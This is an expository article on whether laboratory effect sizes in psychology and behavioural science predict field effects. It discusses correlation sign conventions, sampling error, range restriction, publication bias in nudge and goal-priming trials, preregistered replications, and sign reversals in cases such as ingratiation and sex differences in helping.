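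Inattention explains only part of the gap. In a survey during the trial, 48% of respondents in the Nutri-Score stores said they had noticed labels on the shelves. If only those people responded to Nutri-Score, its effect on them would have been about 0.3 points, a ninth of the laboratory effect.

Chandon, one of the researchers behind the supermarket trial, concluded that good laboratory studies can show the direction of effects and rank interventions, but field experiments are needed to estimate their impact on a population. The laboratory results were useful for a government choosing between four labels, but much less useful for estimating the benefit. A simulation using the laboratory effects estimated that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,680 deaths in France, and Dubois and colleagues suggested rerunning it with their much smaller figures.

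### Errors of size that do not stay constant

Dividing every laboratory effect by 17 would not correct them reliably, because the overestimate for the labels ranged from 12 to 43 times. Hypothetical choices seem to be no more consistent. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* found that its scenarios reliably predicted the direction of an effect, but their estimates of its size varied too widely for a single factor to correct.

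An experiment can predict the direction of a field effect correctly and still mislead a cost-benefit analysis if it overestimates the size. Suppose a reminder letter costs €1, and a scenario experiment suggests that it will make ten more people in every hundred pay a bill on time. Each extra on-time payment would then cost €10. If the letter actually makes only two more people in every hundred pay on time, each one costs €50, and the letters may not be worth sending.

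The success in predicting direction also calls for some caution, because the 20 experiments covered only five nudges and so had only five field results to predict. In *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic about nudges in general. A nudge that works very well under some conditions can do nothing or backfire under others, and they conclude that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will happen.

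Errors that vary in direction can also cancel out in an average. In Mitchell's data, the average effect was 0.17 in both the laboratory and the field, and the mean difference between the two settings was only 0.01. But the laboratory overestimated some effects and underestimated others, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.18, slightly more than the average effect. For a topic with a typical laboratory effect of 0.17, a field effect one standard deviation below expectation would be roughly zero, and one standard deviation above would be about 0.34.

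Averaging the absolute differences prevents this cancelling. *ExAtlas* (2026), which compares predicted effects with the reported results of social science experiments, gives the average absolute error and the average squared error alongside the rank correlation and the share of matching signs. *Research in the Psychological Laboratory* prints all 38 of its pairs, so their average absolute difference can also be calculated. On average, the field effect is 0.06 larger than the laboratory effect, but the average absolute difference is 0.27, which is large compared with the average absolute laboratory effect of 0.38.

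### When the sign is arbitrary

Scoring every relation so that the laboratory effect is positive changes more than just the correlation across the 38 pairs. In the pair on age and mastery of job training, for example, the effects are −0.61 and −0.52, but they would be 0.61 and 0.52 if the original researchers had scored youth instead of age.

Thirteen of the 38 laboratory effects are negative. The table below shows each measure recalculated from the published effects, which are rounded to two decimals. The first results column keeps the published signs, and the second reverses the signs of both effects in those 13 pairs so that every laboratory effect is positive.

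| Measure | Published signs | All laboratory effects positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Regression slope | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Mean difference (laboratory − field) | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Average absolute difference | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Uncentred correlation | 0.78 | 0.78 |

(The published correlation is 0.73, and rounding probably explains the small discrepancy.) The recoding lowers the correlation, which indicates worse agreement, but brings the slope closer to 1, which indicates better agreement. The mean difference also changes direction, so these data cannot show whether laboratory effects are larger on average until someone fixes the signs.

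The pair on age and training shows why recoding lowers the correlation. With the published signs, the average effect is 0.20 in the laboratory and 0.26 in the field. The pair's effects, −0.61 and −0.52, are each about 0.8 below those averages, and the product of the two differences adds roughly 0.63 to the numerator of the correlation formula. After recoding, the averages rise to 0.38 and 0.35. The pair's effects become 0.61 and 0.52, which are 0.23 and 0.17 above the averages and add 0.04. On a graph, the published pairs stretch from large negative effects at the lower left to large positive effects at the upper right. Recoding moves the lower-left points to the upper right, and over this shorter range the same scatter reduces the correlation more.

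The uncentred correlation avoids the problem by leaving out the averages:

Σxy / √(Σx² Σy²)

Reversing both signs in a pair doesn't change the result, because (−x)(−y) equals xy and the squares stay the same. Age and training add 0.32 to the numerator under either coding. The reference point is now zero, meaning no effect, which doesn't depend on how the other topics are scored.

The uncentred correlation of 0.78 isn't necessarily the true level of agreement, since an uncentred correlation can be high merely because most pairs agree on direction. In the invented case where the laboratory gets the order of three topics exactly backwards, the ordinary correlation is −1 and the uncentred one is 0.71. Like the ordinary correlation, the uncentred one also doesn't reflect overall size. For the four nutrition labels it is 0.96, despite the 17-fold gap.

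For most purposes, making every laboratory effect positive is the better convention when computing an ordinary correlation. The correlation then shows whether larger laboratory effects go with larger field effects, and two compilers with the same pairs will get the same answer. The convention is weaker for effects close to zero. One of the 1999 laboratory effects is −0.02, so the convention reverses the sign of its field effect, but a slightly different sample could easily have made the laboratory effect positive and left the field effect's sign unchanged. Since the convention also removes most of the credit for getting the direction right, a compiler who uses it should report how many pairs agree in sign.

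### Why 0.73 is not a 73% chance

Readers of the 1999 compilation could easily take its correlation as a success rate. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman called the correlation "a huge effect", equivalent to a d of 2.14, and argued that it would have been near zero if laboratory research lacked external validity. By the time Mitchell repeated their analysis, 150 works in PsycINFO had cited it, often to suggest that a new laboratory finding was likely to generalize.

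A correlation above zero is a low standard, though, and the correlation of 0.73 does not show how often laboratory effects succeeded in the field. That rate depends on what counts as success. The field effect has the same sign as the laboratory effect in 31 of the 38 pairs (82%). It is between half and twice the laboratory effect's size in 21 pairs (55%), and within 25% of its size in only eight (21%).

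A correlation also depends on how widely the effects in a collection vary. Mitchell noted that the six pairs on sex differences correlate at −0.03, and described their results as inconsistent. The average gap between laboratory and field is 0.22 in these six pairs and 0.28 in the other 32, so by this measure the sex differences agree slightly better. Their correlation is low because most of the effects are small and similar, so modest gaps are enough to change their order. A gap of 0.22 is still large for effects of this size, and in that respect Mitchell's description is fair. But the low correlation does not mean that any one of these laboratory results is a worse guide to the size of the field effect than a typical result among the 38.

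Conversely, adding a few topics with very large effects in both settings would raise the correlation across the collection without bringing any existing pair of effects closer together. A researcher with a new laboratory result on helping, for example, would have no more reason than before to expect a similar effect in the field.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, rightly concluded from Mitchell's study that laboratory research on work was fairly sound overall, but that one should not assume a given laboratory effect would keep its strength, or even its direction, in the field.

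How much agreement is enough depends on the decision. Mitchell pointed out that even a small lab-field correlation may justify starting a new line of research, where a wrong guess wastes one study. A large correlation may not be enough for a government agency considering an expensive programme, because the agency has to know whether that programme's effect will be big enough to justify the cost.

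## Checking both sides for error and selection

A lab-field correlation compares published laboratory and field estimates, both of which contain errors. Some of these errors make the effects look less alike than they are and others make them look more alike, so correcting only for the first kind will overstate the agreement.

### Noise, narrow samples and confounding

Sampling error lowers the correlation. Suppose an effect is exactly d = 0.40 in both settings. A field average from five studies of 40 people each has a standard error of about 0.14, so it could easily come out at 0.26 or 0.54. Across many topics, such random misses scatter the pairs and pull the correlation towards zero:

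observed correlation = true correlation × √(laboratory reliability × field reliability)

Reliability is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between effects rather than chance. Coppock and Green estimated it at 0.78 for their laboratory effects and 0.82 for their field effects. The ordinary correlation across their 21 effects was 0.64, and correcting it for reliability gives 0.64 / √(0.78 × 0.82) = 0.80.

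That correction is probably a little too large. To estimate reliability, Coppock and Green simulated each effect twice, using its standard error, and squared the correlation between the two sets of simulated effects. Reliability is normally the correlation itself, not its square. Without squaring, the two reliabilities are about 0.88 and 0.91, and the corrected correlation is about 0.72. The formula also corrects only for random error. If something else has inflated the correlation of 0.64, dividing by a number below 1 inflates it further.

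Noise does not explain all the disagreement in the 1999 compilation, where many field averages are based on five samples or fewer. The average gap between laboratory and field is 0.27, but it would be about 0.11 if the true effects were identical in both settings and every field average had a standard error of 0.14.

Narrow samples cause a different problem, known as range restriction. Students tend to resemble one another more than people in general do, and a trait cannot explain much of the variation in behaviour if it hardly varies in the sample. If r is the correlation in a broad group, and u is the trait's standard deviation in the narrow group divided by its standard deviation in the broad one, the correlation in the narrow group is

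ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

In the 1997 review of aggression research, aggressive personality correlated with aggression at 0.42 in the field and 0.25 in the laboratory. Range restriction would explain the whole gap if laboratory participants' personality scores varied 56% as much as field participants' scores. This is plausible because the field samples often included violent offenders.

Range restriction can change the lab-field correlation because it doesn't shrink every laboratory effect by the same factor, which would leave the correlation unchanged. It shrinks the effects of traits and can enlarge the effects of treatments. A treatment that adds ten envelopes an hour has an effect of d = 0.50 if the standard deviation is 20 envelopes, and d = 0.67 in a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 15. A compilation that mixes traits and treatments, as the 1999 one does, may therefore rank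 the laboratory effects in the wrong order.

Confounding, where some third factor affects both variables, is mainly a problem for field studies without random assignment. A training course can look useless even if it helps when managers send their weakest workers, and it can look better than it is when the keenest workers volunteer. Either error can make the field effect size differ from that of a sound laboratory experiment. But when the laboratory study is not randomized either, the same confounder may distort both results and make them agree. Upbringing, for example, may contribute to a sex difference in helping both in a laboratory and on a street.

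### How missing pairs can create agreement

If researchers abandon a laboratory effect after it fails in its first field test, there will probably be no meta-analysis of it, and so no pair of laboratory and field effect sizes to include in a compilation. Coppock and Green use eight invented pairs of experiments to show how much such omissions can matter.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
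| Laboratory effect | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Field effect | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −1.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The correlation across all eight pairs is 0.14. It rises to 0.76 if the researcher never reports pairs 1 and 5, where a solid laboratory effect shrinks or reverses in the field. Leaving out pairs 2 and 3 instead, where the laboratory and field effects agree well, would lower it to −0.45.

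Coppock and Green suspect that authors and editors prefer striking comparisons, whether they show very high or very low agreement. They think the published record may exaggerate agreement but have no estimate of how many comparisons are missing. They also note that most of their field experiments began as attempts to confirm or challenge a laboratory result. They suggest starting from established field experiments and designing laboratory versions of them, which would show more directly whether a laboratory can stand in for the field.

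Publication bias also distorts the individual effects. With 30 people per group, an estimate must reach about d = 0.52 to be statistically significant. If only significant results in the predicted direction get published, the published average will be above 0.52 even if the true effect is zero. A compiler will then find two similar, fairly large effects where none exists if both literatures are biased this way, or a mismatch between laboratory and field effects if only the laboratory literature is.

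### What selection does among field trials

It is risky to treat the field effect as the truth when judging laboratory results, as a comparison between two sets of field trials shows. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) used the complete records of two American "nudge units", government teams that test changes to things like letters and emails. They compared the units' 126 randomized trials, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials published in academic journals. The nudges in the journals raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the government units' nudges raised it by 1.4.

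The median treatment group had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government trials, according to the 2020 draft by DellaVigna and Linos. The smallest effect that a typical trial had an 80% chance of detecting was 6.3 percentage points for the journal trials and 0.8 points for the government trials. Many useful nudges would therefore have looked ineffective in a journal-sized trial.

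The journal results also bunched above the threshold for significance, a t statistic of about 1.96. Over four times as many journal papers had a best result between 1.96 and 2.96 as had one between 0.96 and 1.96. The government trials showed no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos estimated in the draft that researchers wrote up and published only about a tenth of trials without a significant result.

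In the published version, they attribute about 70% of the gap, or roughly five of the 7.3 percentage points, to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For instance, the academic trials more often involved contact in person, while the government units relied more on letters and emails. Having academics on the team did not seem to matter, since the government trials that directly involved them had an average effect of only 1.0 points.

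*Scaling Nudges* (2025) offers another partial explanation for the gap between academic and government trials, based on 123 trials from the nudge literature and two large trials of messages encouraging COVID-19 vaccination. Nudges tended to work less well on people who were already unlikely to act, and to look less effective when researchers measured the outcome broadly. A reminder might fill one clinic's appointments by drawing patients from another clinic, so counting vaccinations only at the first clinic would overstate the reminder's effect. If this explanation is right, some of the difference that looks like selection may reflect who took part and what researchers counted. The bunching above the significance threshold is harder to explain this way.

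Whatever the exact split, a compiler who took the field effect from journals would record an effect six times as large as the government figure. A laboratory prediction of 1.4 points would then look like a serious underestimate.

### The dispute over goal priming

For goal priming, field results may be less trustworthy than laboratory results. In a typical field experiment, call-centre employees see a photograph of a woman winning a race, as a subtle cue to achieve. In one fundraising call centre, employees who saw it raised nearly 30% more money.

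Chen, Latham and colleagues (2021), in *An Enumerative Review and a Meta-Analysis of Primed Goal Effects on Organizational Behavior*, combined such experiments with laboratory ones. The average effect was d = 0.42 in the laboratory and d = 0.68 in the field, with the field average based on eight effects and 357 people. Chen and colleagues had predicted that the laboratory effects would be larger. Taken at face value, the result means that a subtle cue works better amid the distractions of a workplace than in a quiet laboratory.

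David Shanks and Miguel Vadillo challenged the field average in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*. They removed an experiment in which commuters at a station thought of uses for a coat hanger, because it did not measure anyone's work, and added six effects that the first team had left out. The resulting 13 effects, with 683 participants, still averaged 0.64, but the small experiments had much larger effects than the big ones. A simple average of their published figures is 0.97 for the six effects based on fewer than 50 people and 0.28 for the five based on more than 65. We would expect this pattern if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

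Shanks and Vadillo tried seven methods of correcting for this bias, and the estimates ranged from −0.71 to 0.64. To avoid picking the methods they liked, they used earlier simulations to check how often each one indicates an effect where none exists, under conditions typical of priming research. Only two methods kept that rate below 20%. One, which extrapolates from the relation between effect size and precision to a study with no sampling error, gave −0.71, though Shanks and Vadillo did not conclude from this that priming makes people work worse. The other, which models the chance that researchers publish a non-significant result, gave 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70.

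If the true effect is 0.30, experiments of this size would detect it only 31% of the time. They would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.65, which is larger than the difference in weight between men and women (0.54). An earlier meta-analysis put the effect of openly setting a goal at only 0.34, so it would be surprising if a photograph had about twice that effect. Shanks and Vadillo conclude that the evidence is too weak to show that goal priming works in the workplace, but they don't claim that it doesn't work, and they say they have inferred publication bias without proving it.

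Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replied in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*. They put the coat-hanger experiment back, since brainstorming is common at work and the commuters were employees. They removed both effects from a study of unpaid election canvassers, which measured performance by the number of doors they knocked on. They also left out one of their own experiments, which had the largest effect of all (1.61), because of its design. The new field average was 0.67, from 11 effects, and the laboratory average was 0.44.

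Some of these choices are reasonable, and dropping the effect of 1.61 worked against their own case. But the two canvassing effects came from the largest samples and were only 0.27 and 0.06, so removing them took away much of the evidence that larger studies find smaller effects. Latham and colleagues also pointed out that no company will hire extra employees to give a psychologist a larger sample, and that combining small studies makes up for their low power. Combining studies reduces random error, but it does not correct the bias from leaving out unpublished ones.

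*Advancing Primed Goal Research in Organizational Behavior* (Chen, Latham and colleagues, 2021) reports that an outside researcher tested the data from the first meta-analysis for publication bias and found a negligible amount. But that test covered the laboratory and field studies together. Latham and colleagues did not correct the field average separately, saying that with so few experiments the possibility of bias was "self-evident". The small number of experiments is a good reason to doubt both the uncorrected 0.67 and any precise correction to it.

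In Replication Index's *Gary Latham* (August 2026), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reanalyzed the data by research group instead of setting. In the dataset behind the 2023 reply, 78% of the results from Latham and close collaborators were statistically significant, compared with 24% of other researchers' results. Similarly, among the field effects that Shanks and Vadillo list, the eight from Latham's circle average 0.93 and the five from other researchers average 0.34. The apparent advantage of the field may therefore be due more to who ran the experiments than to the setting.

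Schimmack also noticed that the first three field results with the race photograph had t values of 2.23, 2.23 and 2.04, all just above the significance threshold. Such values should vary more by chance, and in a simulation so little spread occurred only about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence by itself, because the test covered only three results, which had already attracted suspicion. When Schimmack asked about unpublished failures, Latham said there were none and wrote, "All my priming studies worked probably because I do pilot studies". Pilot studies could help a researcher find a version of the photograph or task that works, but they don't explain why the t values were all just above the threshold.

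Four experiments that Latham published with Guy Itzchakov in 2020 narrow the claim further. In the groups that saw the picture without feedback on their performance, as in the original call-centre study, the effects were 0.35, −0.14, −0.02 and 0.71. Replication Index gives a pooled effect of 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.36. Schimmack suggests that the picture may work only when combined with feedback, if it works at all.

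How closely the laboratory and field effects of goal priming appear to agree depends on which estimates are compared. In the averages from 2021, the laboratory effect is more than a third smaller than the field effect. But an earlier and much larger meta-analysis of laboratory experiments with word primes found an effect of 0.31, almost the same as the corrected field estimate of 0.30. The confidence interval for that field estimate is so wide, however, that the field effect could also be zero or twice as large.

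### Meta-analyses against preregistered replications

Laboratory effect sizes have been tested more directly, through preregistered replications, in which researchers commit to a method and analysis before collecting data. In the largest projects, many laboratories run the same experiment and report the result whatever it is. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, compared meta-analyses with replications of this kind on 15 psychological topics. The effect sizes differed significantly on 12 topics, and those from the meta-analyses were almost three times as large on average. Three standard corrections for publication bias made little difference.

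Even so, topics with larger effects in the meta-analyses tended to have larger effects in the replications. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, calculated a correlation of 0.72 (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.90). Their regression line predicts a replication effect of 0.14 when the meta-analytic effect is 0.40, and 0.46 when it is 0.80. So the effects in a literature can be greatly exaggerated while the order of topics by effect size remains roughly right.

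Lewis and colleagues doubt that publication bias accounts for the whole difference. They recalculated 13 of the meta-analyses using only the results that were non-significant or in the wrong direction, which publication bias could not have favoured. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in 62% of cases the recalculated effect was still larger than the effect in the replication.

Replications may also find smaller effects because they use identical materials at every site. One replication tested whether imagining contact with an outgroup makes people more willing to meet its members. Almost all of its 35 sites used Muslims as the outgroup, although attitudes to Muslims probably differed across the nine countries. The original researchers had usually picked an outgroup to suit their participants. The replication's smaller effect may therefore be what to expect when people use the procedure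 widely without adapting it to local conditions.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a much larger project, which covered 274 claims from 164 papers, about a third of them in psychology. The replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 49% of the papers, and the median effect fell from r = 0.25 to 0.10. The typical replication was almost certain to detect an effect of the original size, so small samples were not the problem. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers selected only positive results, which are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates.

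The original and replication effects had a rank correlation of 0.43. For the 38 pairs in the 1999 compilation, the comparable figure is 0.61, with every laboratory effect scored as positive. The 1999 figures are mostly averages over many studies of established topics, so they are less noisy, which may explain why laboratory effects predicted field effects better than original effects predicted their replications. A single new laboratory finding is more like the claims in the 2026 project than like these averages.

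*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have smaller effects or fewer positive results. Because these were different studies, the comparison is less direct than repeating the same experiment.

### Whether the 1999 conclusion survives

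Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman thought the agreement they found supported both kinds of research. The laboratory results seemed to hold outside the laboratory, and the field studies, though less controlled, seemed to have found real causal relations. This argument works if the errors in laboratory and field studies are independent.

That is reasonable for some errors. Chance errors in a laboratory study are independent of those in a field study. A match between a randomized laboratory experiment and an observational field study also suggests that confounding did not badly distort the field result. But most of the 38 pairs concern traits such as sex or personality, so the same confounder may affect both results. Laboratory and field researchers also share the incentive to publish significant results in the predicted direction.

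Selective publication could produce a high lab-field correlation even if every true effect were zero. Suppose researchers study 20 topics with no true effect, predicting a positive effect for ten and a negative effect for the other ten. If only significant results in the predicted direction get published, the published effects might average about 0.6 in both the lab and the field for the first ten topics, and about −0.6 for the other ten. The correlation across topics would then be close to 1.

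Scoring every laboratory effect as positive removes this illusion and still leaves a correlation of 0.56 in the 1999 data. Bias could produce that correlation only if the topics with the most inflated laboratory effects also tended to have the most inflated field effects. This could happen to some extent if, for example, a fashionable topic attracts small, hurried studies in both settings. It is unlikely to explain the whole correlation, because some of the averages are based on dozens or hundreds of samples, and the ranking of effects held up fairly well when other researchers used preregistered replications instead of meta-analyses.

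The claim that larger laboratory effects tend to go with larger field effects therefore still holds, at least for well-studied topics. The sizes are much less certain, and agreement between laboratory and field estimates offers little reassurance if selection has inflated both. In Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit*, Schimmack objects to a textbook that uses Mitchell's later compilation to reassure students that laboratory effects carry over to everyday life, when many of those effects may be inflated or may not replicate even in another laboratory.

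The 1999 conclusion is weakest where it vindicates field research. The nudge trials and the goal-priming experiments show that field averages can also be badly inflated, and a similarly inflated laboratory average would appear to confirm them. A stronger test would compare preregistered laboratory replications with complete records of field trials, like those the two nudge units kept.

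## Why some effects change sign

In some matched pairs, the laboratory and field effects point in opposite directions. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* reports 30 of these sign reversals among 215 pairs (14%), leaving out two pairs in which one effect was exactly zero. Most came from social psychology, where 21 of 80 effects reversed (26.3%), compared with 2 of 71 (2.8%) in industrial-organizational psychology.

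The contrast depends partly on who classifies the pairs. These figures use the subject codes of PsycINFO, a database of psychological research, which puts 19 pairs under statistics and methods. Four of those 19 changed sign, including two on leaders' styles and work performance. When Mitchell classified the pairs without knowing the codes, and assigned the methods pairs to the subfields they dealt with, 18 of 80 pairs in social psychology (23%) and 8 of 96 in I-O psychology (8%) changed sign. The difference is still larger than chance would easily produce, but it shrinks from ninefold to less than threefold.

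Small laboratory effects changed sign in the field far more often than large ones. The rate was 22.7% for effects up to r = 0.20, 6.1% for those between 0.20 and 0.40, and 2.6% for larger ones. These percentages correspond to 25 of 110 small effects, 4 of 66 medium ones and 1 of 39 large ones. The one large effect almost certainly comes from the outlying pair on distance and group boundaries that Mitchell left out of the correlations, because that pair had a positive laboratory effect and a negative field effect. If so, none of the large effects included in the correlations changed sign.

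The simplest reason is that a small effect needs to shift less to cross zero, as Fradera (2012) pointed out in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?* The gaps between laboratory and field effects in Mitchell's data have a standard deviation of 0.18. By a rough calculation, if field effects were normally distributed around the laboratory effect with that standard deviation, about 29% of effects of r = 0.10 would reverse, 5% of effects of 0.30, and 0.3% of effects of 0.50. The observed rates are fairly close to these, so we don't need to assume that small effects have some special weakness to explain why they reverse more often. But the standard deviation of 0.18 reflects both real differences between settings and error, and the calculation cannot separate them.

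### Telling a reversal from noise

Sampling error can give laboratory and field estimates opposite signs even when the true effect is the same in both settings. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.10, the laboratory average comes from 20 studies of 40 people each, and the field average comes from five studies of the same size. The two averages would have opposite signs 28% of the time. If the true effect were d = 0.50, this would happen in about one in 5,000 comparisons.

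If the laboratory confidence interval lies entirely on one side of zero and the field interval entirely on the other, sampling error is unlikely to explain the change of sign. The first compilation, by Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman, contains six reversals among its 38 pairs. In a seventh pair, on sex and leadership style, the field effect rounds to zero. The table gives the effects as d, with the 95% interval where the compilers had one.

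| Relation | Laboratory | Field | Samples (laboratory, field) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ingratiation and evaluations | 0.38 (0.33 to 0.43) | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.00) | 54, 15 |
| Test expectancy and recognition tests | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.28 (0.14 to 0.42) | 41, 14 |
| Sex and leader effectiveness | 0.07 (−0.06 to 0.20) | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.01) | 20, 56 |
| Taking part in goal setting and performance | −0.03 (−0.86 to 0.80) | 0.12 (−0.34 to 0.59) | 13, 4 |
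| Sex and helping (men higher) | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.09) | 0.27 (no interval) | 16, 83 |
| Explaining good outcomes by task difficulty, and depression | −0.20 (no interval) | 0.61 (no interval) | 9, 2 |

Only ingratiation and test expectancy meet the standard. Test expectancy is how the kind of test students expect affects their results, and the case that meets the standard involves recognition tests, such as multiple choice. For essay and recall tests, the effect had the same sign in both settings, at 0.60 in the laboratory and 0.33 in classrooms.

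Even in these two pairs, one of the signs is uncertain. The laboratory and field averages for ingratiation clearly differ, since the gap between them is more than ten times its standard error, but the field average is only just below zero. If the true field effect were zero, a significantly negative average would still occur one time in 40. For test expectancy, the sign of the laboratory average is uncertain.

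The reversals for leader effectiveness and goal-setting participation could easily be noise. The laboratory and field intervals for both effects include zero, and those for participation are so wide that even matching signs would have been weak evidence of agreement.

The field average for helping has no confidence interval, but the reversal is probably real. With 83 field samples, an average of 0.27 would be compatible with zero only if the effects in individual samples had a standard deviation of at least about 1.25, a very wide spread on a scale where 0.8 counts as a large effect. The depression reversal is impossible to judge. Its field average comes from two groups of hospital patients, and it is the only reversal among ten pairs from the same meta-analysis, so it may be the most extreme of ten noisy results.

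Mitchell counted signs without testing each pair this way, so the 30 reversals in the larger set probably include some noise as well. The count is best read as how often the published laboratory average would have predicted the wrong sign for the published field average.

### Flattery in the laboratory and at work

Ingratiation means trying to make someone like you to gain something, for instance through flattery, agreement or favours. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) is the source of the pair in the table. Across all the studies, ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a clearly larger one on liking. The effects varied with the setting, the tactic, how transparent it was, the judge's sex, whether the judge was the target or only watched, and whether the ingratiator was dealing with a superior, an equal or a subordinate.

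Any of these features could reverse the sign of the average effect if laboratory and field studies differed on it. Tactics, for example, can have opposite effects. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, a forum article that summarises Gordon's tables, gives average effects of d = 0.31 for flattery, 0.77 for modesty and −0.17 for self-promotion. If four in five field studies tested self-promotion and the rest tested flattery, the field average would be about −0.07, even if each tactic worked exactly as well at work as in the laboratory. This mix is hypothetical, because the article does not break the tactics down by setting.

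The article attributes the negative field average to the better control in laboratory experiments. This explanation is weak, because better control can make an effect look larger by reducing the variation around it but doesn't change its sign.

A comment below the article suggests a better explanation, which is how transparent the flattery is. In Gordon's analysis, the setting stopped being a significant predictor once transparency was taken into account. Colleagues know how someone normally behaves and what that person stands to gain, whereas a stranger in a short experiment knows neither. If transparency explains the difference, flattery may work the same way in both settings, succeeding when its motive is hidden and failing when it is obvious. The evidence is thin, because there are only 15 field samples and obvious flattery is more common in the field, so a regression may be unable to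 separate transparency from setting.

Reverse causation is also possible when field researchers only measure how much employees flatter. An employee who expects a poor review has more reason to flatter the boss, so flattery could be correlated with poor ratings even if flattery raises ratings. Laboratory experimenters avoid this problem by deciding who flatters.

Later reviews cast doubt on the negative field average itself, because none of them reproduces it. In *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, Peck and Levashina (2017) combined 42 effects from 18 articles, expressed as correlations corrected for measurement error. They separated self-promotion from tactics aimed at pleasing the other person, which are closer to ingratiation.

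| Tactics and outcome | Laboratory | Field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-focused, interview ratings | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Other-focused, interview ratings | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Other-focused, job performance ratings | no studies | 0.25 |

Peck and Levashina also cite a 2003 review by Higgins, Judge and Ferris, in which ingratiation had an effect of r = 0.33 in the laboratory and 0.21 in the field. The field effect is equivalent to a d of about 0.43, well above −0.07. A 2009 review by Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi found that impression management had slightly larger effects on interview ratings in the field than in the laboratory.

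These reviews cover somewhat different tactics and outcomes from Gordon's. The job performance figure comes from only four estimates, one of which seems to account for about nine-tenths of the 4,113 people. Still, the reversal with the narrowest intervals in the 1999 table now looks specific to 15 field samples and probably does not hold for workplaces in general. A narrow interval shows that more studies of the same kind would give a similar average, but other kinds of field study may give a different one.

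The remaining difference is in the size of self-promotion's effect, which was nearly twice as large in laboratory interviews. Peck and Levashina had predicted a smaller effect in the field because real interviewers have to answer for the people they hire, which gives them a reason to look beyond how applicants present themselves. People judging a mock interview face no consequences, and they may assume that everything the experimenter shows them is relevant. This could explain why self-promotion has a smaller effect in the field, but not why tactics aimed at pleasing the interviewer had a slightly larger effect there.

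### Who helps, and with what

In a 1986 review of 172 studies by Alice Eagly and Maureen Crowley, men helped more than women on average in the field, but women helped more in the laboratory. Eagly and Crowley attributed sex differences in helping to social roles. In their account, the male role encourages heroic and chivalrous help, such as stepping in when a stranger is in trouble, while the female role encourages nurturing and caring, mostly within close and lasting relationships.

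The direction of the sex difference should then depend on what kind of help is needed. A field experimenter might stage a collapse on a train or a car breakdown. Helping then means approaching a stranger, perhaps at some risk and in front of other people, which suits the male role. A laboratory is safer and more private, so it offers fewer chances for heroism. On this reading, the field and laboratory results can both be correct, because the studies measured different kinds of help.

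The field average is also a poor guide to everyday helping. Social psychologists have mostly studied brief encounters with strangers, which leaves out much of the help that the female role encourages. A field study of who looks after a sick parent might well find a sex difference in the opposite direction from the 83 field samples. In that case, the laboratory average would have predicted the sign better than the existing field average.

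The role explanation fits the reversal, but other explanations would too, because the two groups of studies differed in many ways. A more convincing test would vary the danger or the audience within a single setting. If men's lead grew in the laboratory when the experimenter added risk, and shrank on the street when nobody else was watching, the kind of help would explain the reversal much better than the setting would.

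### Whether social psychology just studies smaller effects

Social psychology's high rate of reversals might come from studying more small effects, which reverse most often. Mitchell offers this as a partial explanation for the subfield's weaker results. Of the 81 laboratory effects in social psychology, 53 were small, 20 medium and 8 large. The 72 in I-O psychology were spread more evenly, with 29 small, 22 medium and 21 large.

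Applying the overall reversal rates to each subfield's mix of effect sizes tests this explanation. For social psychology, this gives 53 × 0.227 + 20 × 0.061 + 8 × 0.026, or about 13.5 reversals.

| Subfield | Expected from sizes | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social psychology | 13.5 of 81 (17%) | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| I-O psychology | 8.5 of 72 (12%) | 2 of 71 (3%) |

The mix of sizes predicts a gap of about 5 percentage points, but the actual gap is 23.5, so size in this sense accounts for only about a fifth of it.

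This calculation is crude. The two subfields supply about 70% of all the pairs, so the overall rates already reflect their results. Many pairs come from the same meta-analysis and are not independent. The result also depends on the PsycINFO codes. Under Mitchell's classification, the gap is only about 14 points, and the mix of effect sizes might explain a larger share of it. The article's data can't test this, because it reports the numbers of small, medium and large effects only under the PsycINFO codes.

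The most serious problem is that the bands are wide. Effects of r = 0.02 and r = 0.19 both count as small, but with a scatter of 0.18 the first would change sign about 46% of the time and the second about 15%. If most small effects in social psychology were near zero and most in I-O psychology were near 0.20, effect size would explain more than the calculation suggests.

In the published totals, only five medium or large effects reversed across the whole collection, so at least 16 of social psychology's 21 reversals must have been small effects. That is at least 30% of the field's 53 small effects. In I-O psychology, at most 2 of 29 small effects (7%) reversed. Even if all 29 had been at the top of the small-effect band, a scatter of 0.18 would have produced about four reversals.

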